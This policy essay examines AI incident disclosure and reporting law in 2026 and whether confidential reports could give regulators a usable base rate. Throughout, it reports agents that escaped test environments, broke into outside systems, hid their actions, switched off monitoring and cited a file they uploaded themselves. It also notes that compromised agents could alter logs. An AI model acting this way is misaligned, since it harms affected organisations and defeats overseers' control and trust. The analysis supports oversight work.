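In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

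OpenAI officials had already known about the posts that filled an abandoned wiki and decided not to disclose them, according to a Reuters article published in The Business Times as *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had described before. This explanation has some merit, because the posts hurt nobody and, as The Next Web found, did not fit cleanly into any category in the European code. But OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a software repository, only after others had reported it, and that intrusion was harder to dismiss as harmless.

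Outsiders had some part in bringing most of the cases to light. Hugging Face announced its own breach, but researchers exposed the wiki, and Google confirmed an incident after a press report. OpenAI privately told the Australian government about an incident, which the prime minister then made public. Testers found the two cases that OpenAI published in August.

OpenAI also disclosed some events on its own initiative. On 20 July, a day before it admitted the attack on Hugging Face, it announced that it had paused a different unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator thezvi praised the company for pausing the model and talking about it, but complained that it seemed not to grasp how serious the problem was.

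On 16 September, less than two weeks after the wiki story, OpenAI published six further reports of misbehaviour by its models. In one, a model couldn't find a source for its answer, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that. The earliest case dated from October 2025, 11 months before the public learned about it. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

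The announcement, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, also set out rules for future disclosures. Any employee can flag an incident, and safety staff then decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the deadlines:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
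| Large investigation, for complex cases and those that affect outsiders | None |

OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident would have belonged in the last group. The company has therefore promised to disclose its simplest incidents fastest and has set no deadline for the worst ones. Careful investigation takes time, so the select agent rules separate the first notice from the full report. OpenAI could similarly publish a short notice first and explain the incident once it has investigated.

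OpenAI's framework is voluntary, and company employees decide what to publish. OpenAI warned readers not to use the reports to judge how often its models misbehave.

### Did California's law cover the breach?

KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Both reasons are slightly overstated. The law's deception category requires no harm, and the exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question.

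KQED also describes an incident in April, when an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a closed system and sent out a message because a researcher had dared it to try. It then did more than the researcher had asked. The test was meant to see whether the model could escape, so the exclusion would probably apply at least to the escape. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment and did not intend to provoke an attack on a real company.

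In a July piece for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena examined each condition of the deception category and concluded that the three state laws arguably did not cover the breach.

- *Deception against the developer.* The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which arguably counts. But they may simply have used every means they had, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it.
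- *Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.* This was arguably met, for the reason above.
- *Materially increased catastrophic risk.* This was the hardest to satisfy. Nobody was hurt, the financial damage was small, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat.

The case for a duty to report looked stronger by September. Press accounts such as The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) described an agent that had tried to hide its actions. OpenAI had called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and evidence that agents could get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. That would make it awkward for the company to argue that the breach revealed no material increase in catastrophic risk. But a developer has only 15 days to decide whether to file. If OpenAI discovered the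 incident on 20 July, a report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks before it published its full account.

OpenAI may have filed a report with California's Office of Emergency Services anyway. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. A report to the office would be exempt from public records requests, so the public can't tell whether the state received a report, a phone call or nothing.

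Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was strong and that he had needed a bill the governor would sign, but that the work was not finished. On 4 September, he and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to negotiate an independently verified safety pact. They explained, in a statement quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They presented the pact as an addition to legislation, not a replacement.

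A stronger candidate for a mandatory report emerged in October, when OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions this as part of the state's case. The deception category seems to have been written for this kind of behaviour, but the developer would still have to judge that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

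### The lawsuit and the 80 incidents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the breach in September, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued the company on 16 November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it, the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. That is at most a third of the alleged total.

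Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound similar to it. But OpenAI supplied the count, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that it does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been minor, comparable to a torn outer glove in a laboratory. No court has tested the allegations, and the count is hard to interpret without OpenAI's definition of losing control.

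Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. In *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, Lecher (2026) writes that Bonta told reporters the company had not given details of dozens of the incidents. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

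The state learned the number through an investigation, not through SB 53's reporting system. The lawsuit relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community. Press accounts mention no claim that OpenAI failed to file a report under SB 53. This is consistent with the view that SB 53 did not require a report, although the state may have had other reasons for choosing broader claims.

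Bonta's complaint drew partly on OpenAI's own publications, including the October disclosure about disabled monitoring. Developers that have published less may conclude that they were wise to do so. A registered laboratory could have drawn the same lesson from the suspension letter that cited the laboratory's own reports of missing stock. But staying silent has become riskier too, because Bonta also faults OpenAI for disclosures it did not make.

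### How candid were the companies?

Developers were arguably more open than the law required. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach describes its own mistakes in detail, including the missed warnings in May. The company worked with outside security advisers, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation on the same day. No registered laboratory has to publish anything comparable about an accident. OpenAI had also become faster by the time of the single misuse of a chatbot on 20 September. It noticed within minutes and reported the episode by 25 September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The training run still continued for two hours, according to the complaint, because nothing stopped it automatically.

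The delays are harder to excuse. OpenAI deliberately held back the wiki episode and took about a month to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

A company may disclose late because it was slow to notice an incident, rather than because it was hiding one. But most of the detailed accounts appeared after someone outside had found the incident or after similar cases had made headlines, which suggests that outside discovery did more than candour to bring these incidents to light. The evidence is inconclusive, because any incident a company kept secret would be missing from the record.

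None of these accounts reports a theft of model weights. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack and promised tighter control over access to weights, but it did not say that anyone had copied them. The lack of reported thefts is not very reassuring. When an agent breaks into another organization, the victim may notice and disclose it, as Hugging Face did. But if someone quietly copies a model's weights, only the developer is in a position to notice, and California's law would not require it to report the theft unless somebody got hurt.

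## Would confidential reports give a usable base rate for AI?

A base rate is usable if it helps a regulator tell a bad year from an ordinary one, or see whether a new rule made a difference. Confidential reports could supply such a rate for frontier AI if six premises hold, at least roughly:

1. Developers notice their incidents.
2. Developers classify similar incidents alike.
3. Developers report the incidents they notice.
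4. Regulators can divide the count by a sensible measure of exposure.
5. Enough incidents happen for the rate to mean something.
6. The counts stay comparable from one year to the next.

The premises behind a usable base rate look much stronger for AI agents that leave their permitted bounds than for theft of model weights. The law mostly doesn't require developers to report such escapes, but if it did, a rough rate might be possible within a few years. A useful rate for theft is very unlikely.

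### Noticing

A laboratory can discover a missing vial by counting its stock, but a developer can't detect copied weights that way because the original stays in place. The developer has to find traces of the copying, such as a very large transfer out of its network, and those traces may not last. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU logging rules set a minimum retention period of only six months, and that an attack that builds up slowly might be discovered later than that. By then, the developer might already have deleted the evidence. They also warn that a compromised agent could alter the logs of its own actions, and that an attacker who knows the reporting rules could design an attack that never shows up in a report.

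Automated monitoring misses many incidents even when there is no attacker. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. People can notice when a service breaks, but nobody outside the company would notice stolen weights until somebody used them, and perhaps not even then.

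Developers also monitor agents by reading the reasoning the agents write as they work. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of 18 incidents involving AI agents, notes that in experiments, penalizing this reasoning made it harder to monitor. A developer that trains an agent not to write down bad plans may therefore notice fewer of the agent's incidents.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an incident and a public incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI caused it, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up for the database and judged to be in scope. Because the pass rates multiply, only 26 percent of incidents would reach the database if each filter let through 80 percent. A confidential report to a state office has to pass most of the same filters.

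AI agents do, however, leave far better records than laboratory workers do. A needlestick can't be reconstructed from a log, but OpenAI found its agent's entry into the Australian Medicare portal weeks later by searching old runs. An escaped agent also usually ends up in someone else's system, and the owner may notice it first. Developers could therefore probably find most serious escapes eventually, if they kept their logs and searched them. Neither advantage helps much with theft, because a thief has good reason to avoid the logs and the developer is the only victim, which leaves no outside owner to notice.

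### Classifying

The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, about 700 (one for each agent that took part) or about 17,600 (one for each action that Hugging Face reconstructed). Sidhu and colleagues say nobody has settled when an AI incident begins and ends, or whether the same failure in many deployments is one incident or many.

Lemieux and Abouzeid propose counting one incident whenever a single agent, or a coordinated group of agents, departs from a particular norm, and not counting repetitions of the same departure separately. This rule is sensible, but the state laws contain nothing like it. A developer that logged each agent separately would appear hundreds of times more dangerous than one that followed the rule.

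They also point out that what counts as a departure depends on whose rule is applied, and that the user, the developer and the owner of an affected system may have different rules. OpenAI did not think its agents' posts on an abandoned German wiki were a security incident, but the people who ran the wiki might have disagreed.

Companies can exploit vague definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and rail. In one example, the road safety regulator had not made clear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled its cars for the problem the regulator had identified. The paper leaves out cases in which an outsider compromises an AI system, so its findings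 apply better to escapes than to theft.

In a second example, some states exempted encrypted personal data from their breach notification laws, and companies then stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in the states that closed this loophole. California leaves a much larger gap, because a theft of model weights must be reported only if it injures someone.

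*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a definition of an incident that is harder to dodge. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable dangers. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. Suppose one claim is that the model can't help a non-expert attack the electricity grid. If the developer then found a user getting step-by-step coaching for an attack on a substation, it would have to report this, whether or not the attack succeeded.

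The definition covers near misses and makes developers do much of the sorting in advance. Ortega concedes that it also encourages them to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the government review each case before release. Developers that made different claims would also have to report different events, so a regulator couldn't meaningfully add up their reports. The proposal covers only publicly released systems, while many of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing.

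Developers wouldn't have to classify incidents themselves if they described what happened in enough detail for a single office to apply one counting rule to every report, much as the CDC decides for itself whether a laboratory's report describes a loss, a release or neither. With perhaps ten developers, officials could read every report in full. They would need to know how many AI agents took part, which systems they entered and what limits they crossed. California's "short and plain statement" might not include any of this.

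### Candour

Reporting has had mixed results in other industries. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. But only 23 of 800 American railroad companies joined NASA's confidential scheme for reporting near misses, which was modeled on its aviation scheme. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note some evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They suggest that reporting works best for risks that the reporter and the regulator both want to reduce.

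This may explain the wildlife figure, since few people blame an airline for hitting a bird. For the same reason, AI developers might report the thefts they know about more readily than their agents' escapes. A company robbed by foreign spies is a victim and may want the FBI's help, while a company whose agent broke into someone else's server is at fault. Developers might still hide a theft if it could frighten customers and investors, or reveal that the company had not followed its own safety framework.

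There are reasons to expect AI developers to report fairly candidly. There are few developers, and each would deal with the same office year after year, so a company that officials caught hiding something would suffer for it in later dealings. California and Illinois protect some employees who speak up, and victims and outside testers often know about an escape too. Confidential reports would also keep the details from competitors.

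The reasons to expect companies to be cautious are at least as strong. California's lawsuit against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own disclosures. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer, because AI companies compete in ways that discourage sharing and have virtually no labour unions, which help run some aviation reporting programmes. Pustozerova and colleagues write that companies may under-report to protect their intellectual property, and cite as a precedent the long-standing difficulty of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention.

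Confidentiality is also harder to guarantee with so few companies. If California's yearly summary lists two incidents, a developer that filed one of them knows that a competitor filed the other, and news coverage may suggest which competitor. If one company files many more reports than the rest, readers will probably link a high total to that company.

The usual protections work badly with such small numbers. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend categories broad enough that each contains several reports, but two incidents are too few for that. They also warn that a company could file reports designed to extract information from the published totals. If a regulator hid every category with fewer than five reports, for example, a competitor could file four dubious ones, and if the category then appeared, it would know that someone else had filed at least one. The regulator could instead add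 or subtract a small random number before publication. An error of two or three would hardly matter in the select agent program's total of 273 releases, but it would equal or exceed a total of two.

Incomplete reports can still give a usable rate if the regulator can estimate how many incidents are missing. It could do this by comparing the reports with a list of incidents that outsiders found independently. Suppose that developers report 60 escapes in a year and outsiders find 20, of which the developers also reported 15. The developers have then reported 75 percent of the escapes that outsiders found, so the true total is probably about 80. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends that governments support independent incident databases partly to cross-check industry reports.

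The calculation assumes that the lists are independent. If developers report an escape because an outsider has already found it, the overlap will be too large and the developers will look more candid than they are. Outsiders prompted several of the disclosures in 2026, so this would be a serious problem. Officials could reduce it by recording whether each developer filed before or after hearing from the outsider, and leaving out the reports filed after.

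### The denominator

The three most obvious denominators suit different events.

| Denominator | Event it suits best | Who has the figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-years | Any rare, serious incident | Anyone, once New York and Illinois publish their lists | Treats a small company and a giant alike |
| People with access to weights | Theft by insiders | The developer | Ignores outside hackers and automated accounts |
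| Agent runs | Escapes | The developer | Mixes routine tasks with dangerous tests |

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose that in one year developer A has ten escapes in 2 million agent runs and developer B has two in 100,000. A's rate per developer-year is five times B's. Per million runs, though, A has 5 escapes and B has 20, so B's rate is four times A's. The second comparison is fairer if the two companies use their agents for similar work.

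Confidential reports may not give a usable base rate, because the rate depends greatly on the kind of work the agents are doing. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, agents overstepped their limits in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 in 100. OpenAI says it reviewed billions of runs when it found the Medicare breach. If the company lost control of its agents 80 times, as California alleges, and had only one billion runs, the rate would be 8 in 100 million, about a million times lower.

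Neither figure is a sensible estimate of how often AI agents escape. The institute gave its agents hacking tasks and live internet access, while most of OpenAI's runs were presumably routine, and the 80 alleged incidents may not come from the same set of runs. A regulator would have to count runs separately by risk, for example those with internet access and those that test hacking skill. It would also need to allow for length, probably by counting agent-hours instead of runs, because an agent that works for five days has more opportunities to misbehave than one that answers a single question.

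The number of people with access to model weights is the closest equivalent to the select agent program's 8,902 approved people. It would be a reasonably good denominator for insider theft, but a developer could halve it while the number of software accounts that can read the weights grew. The risk from outside hackers depends more on how many copies of the weights exist and who wants them, and the regulator could count the copies but not the people who want them.

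Even the number of developers is less certain than it looks, because the laws cover companies that use more than a set amount of computing power in training, which outsiders can't easily measure. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies, many may conclude that it doesn't, as happened with an earlier AI policy in New York.

Regulators lack denominators mostly because they lack access to the data. Developers already record who can open which files and how long their agents run. A regulator could ask for three or four numbers once a year and publish rates on several bases, just as the select agent figures allow rates per entity and per person. None of the three state laws expressly requires developers to supply such numbers.

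### The rule of three

Nobody has publicly reported a theft of weights from the large developers covered by the new state laws since those laws began to take effect. A simple calculation shows that this clean record is weak evidence that theft is rare.

Suppose that thefts happen independently, at an average rate of *r* per developer per year. The probability of seeing none in *n* developer-years is e^(−*rn*), which is about 5 percent when *rn* = 3 and smaller at higher rates. If *n* developer-years pass without a theft, the true rate is therefore below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

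| Observation with no events | Years observed (*n*) | Upper limit on yearly rate (3/*n*) | Upper limit if half of events go unnoticed or unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten developers for one year | 10 | 30% | 60% |
| 230 entities for one year | 230 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Ten developers for 30 years | 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 230 entities for 21 years | 4,830 | 0.06% | 0.12% |

The last row roughly describes the select agent program, which has confirmed no theft since 2003. The row is conservative because the program had more than 230 entities for much of that time.

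If ten developers report no thefts in a year, the true average could therefore still be as high as three thefts a year across the industry. To bring the upper limit down to 1 percent per developer per year, a regulator would need 300 developer-years without a theft, or 30 years of reports from ten companies. By then the companies, models and thieves would all be different, so the early reports would be of little use for estimating the current risk.

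A limit of 30 percent is not an estimate that thefts happen that often. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule can make side effects that nobody has observed look more common than they are. (With only ten developers the rule also overstates the limit slightly if the question is whether a given company suffers any theft in a year. The exact figure is 26 percent.)

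The third column assumes that developers detect and report every theft. If they notice only a share *d* of thefts and report a share *c* of those, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *d* × *c*). If developers noticed and reported only one theft in ten, a clean year for ten companies would rule out only rates above three thefts per company a year. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any medical trial that found no harm how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. For stolen weights, nobody outside the companies knows how thoroughly they look, and there are few companies and few years to observe.

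Drug regulators face a similar problem after a medicine goes on sale, because they depend on doctors and patients to report side effects. According to the same drug safety paper, regulatory guidance advises companies not to calculate how common a side effect is from its reporting rate. Regulators still use the reports to spot new dangers. Confidential reports about AI could be just as useful for this, even if they never produced a reliable rate.

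Escapes are more promising because there are more of them. If a company recorded 80 in a year, the true yearly average would probably be between about 63 and 100, allowing only for chance, which is precise enough for most purposes. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a halving in the rate, a regulator would need roughly 50 events in the first year.

The usual margin of error for a count assumes that the events are independent, and escapes often aren't. One badly configured test can produce a dozen, and several companies may use the same testing firm. If 80 escapes came from eight underlying mistakes, the relative uncertainty would be closer to that of a count of eight, where the true average could be anywhere from about 3 to 16. A regulator should therefore count causes as well as escapes, and might learn more from the causes.

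### Comparability over time

The select agent program's totals became harder to compare across years when the government changed what it counted as a release, and again when it removed three *Brucella* species from the list. This will probably happen more often with AI statistics, because lawmakers are already discussing amendments and a federal law, and changes in the technology make categories obsolete. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a list of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other" on such a list.

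Good policy can also make counts from different years hard to compare. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that a new system start with a narrow set of harms and widen it as officials learn from the reports, as California did by repeatedly amending its data breach law. They expect that governments would have to update any computing-power threshold very frequently, which would change the number of companies counted. They also suggest exempting developers from some mandatory reporting if they carry out verifiable testing before release. That might reward careful companies, but it would remove them from the statistics and make the rest of the industry look worse.

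Some of the change in the figures will reflect real changes in the models. Next year's models may be better behaved than this year's, or better at breaking out. At the same time, developers will improve their monitoring and find more incidents.

When a definition changes, regulators can count one year's reports under both the old rule and the new one. The reports would have to be detailed enough to recount, and because they are confidential, only the regulator could do it. Repeating a fixed test would help separate changes in the models from changes in reporting. If the UK institute ran the same 122 simulations on each new model and the share with unsanctioned actions stayed near 8 percent while reported escapes tripled, better reporting or heavier use would be a likelier explanation than worse models. The test would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass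 it.

### Which remedies repair which premises

Each of the common proposals for better reporting helps with some premises and leaves others untouched.

| Proposal | Premises it mainly helps | What it does not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports | Enough events | Thefts that nobody notices |
| Separate forms for theft and escape | Classification, candour | Detection, small numbers |
| Mandatory nil returns | Candour, denominator | Careless or false zeros |
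| Inspection rights | Noticing, candour | Thefts that leave no trace |
| Limits on penalties | Candour | Anything the developer hasn't noticed |

Including near misses would add the most reports. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18 percent caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. No one knows the ratio for AI, so a regulator couldn't convert a rate of near misses into a rate of thefts. It could still see whether near misses were becoming more or less common.

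The Frontier Model Forum fears that a broad duty would bury serious reports, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report differently and make the data less comparable. A rule like one used in nuclear regulation might avoid both problems. Ortega describes an American plant that had to notify the regulator in 2024 because its secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down. The duty depended on whether a barrier was working, which is fairly easy to establish, rather than on how close the plant came to disaster.

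An AI equivalent might be any period in which an agent had internet access that its developer had not intended, or in which monitoring was switched off. Developers could report monthly counts of these periods and file a full report only when an agent reached an outside system. That would give the regulator plenty of events to count without excessive paperwork.

Separate forms for theft and escape would each collect the details relevant to that kind of incident. The case for separating them is stronger in AI than it was for laboratories, where the main argument was candour. Wei and Heim note that details of a security weakness can help attackers, while others need information about safety hazards to learn from them. With separate forms, a state could publish the causes of escapes fairly freely and keep the details of thefts secret.

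The least burdensome proposal is to require nil returns, which are signed statements that a company had nothing to report. Laboratories file Form 3 only when something happens, so nobody could tell whether the 201 entities that filed none had been safe, careless or secretive. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries. A city where 99 percent of residents report having had none is probably safer than one where only 10 percent answer at all.

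A nil return also has an executive sign a statement that no incidents occurred, which makes it riskier for a company to hide one it knows about. Developers could use the same form to report denominators, such as agent-hours and the number of people with access to weights. Perhaps ten companies would file, making ten short forms a year, or forty if the states added the form to the quarterly summaries that large developers already send.

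How much a report of zero incidents tells us depends on how thoroughly the company looked. Companies should therefore state on the form what share of agent runs they reviewed, how long they keep their logs and whether they checked for unusual transfers of large files. These details would distinguish a developer that found nothing after reviewing 1 percent of its runs from one that found nothing after reviewing them all.

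**Inspection rights** can help find both incidents a company missed and incidents it didn't report candidly, because inspectors can compare its reports with its internal records. Ortega proposes giving a government agency access to the model, its logs and the developer's documents after an incident, and cites as a precedent the select agent program's power to enter laboratories without warning. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator stationed at least two of its staff at every plant. A similar arrangement for AI would be affordable because there are so few frontier developers, though the government would struggle to match the companies' salaries for people who can read the logs.

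Inspectors couldn't rely on random checks. If they examined 10,000 runs and found no unreported escapes, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate, which would allow up to 300,000 escapes across a billion runs. They would do better to concentrate on risky runs, such as hacking tests and long tasks with internet access.

A regulator could also measure the detection rate *d*, rather than guess it, by staging thefts with the agreement of a developer's senior managers. If contractors tried to smuggle out a dummy file as large as the weights 20 times and security staff caught them 12 times, the company would probably notice between 40 and 80 percent of similar attempts. Real thieves may be more skilful, so this is closer to an upper limit. Still, staged thefts seem the most direct way to find out how much a clean record means.

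Limits on penalties would help only by making reporters more candid, and how much they help depends on who promises them. Wei and Heim find that systems which try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible are rare, because the two aims call for opposite designs. Systems for learning from incidents often belong to an agency without regulatory power, as in aviation. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legal safe harbours could reduce under-reporting.

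California's emergency services office, which receives the reports, could not offer much protection on its own. The attorney general sued OpenAI under broader laws, so a promise from the office would not have stopped him. The legislature would have to write the protection into law, with exceptions like those in aviation.

Leniency has a drawback, because fear of enforcement also prevents harm. In states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average, according to research that Wei and Heim cite, possibly because companies became more careful. A law could keep much of that pressure and still encourage reporting by penalizing companies much more for hiding an incident than for having one. California currently sets the same maximum fine for failing to report an incident as for breaking a safety framework.
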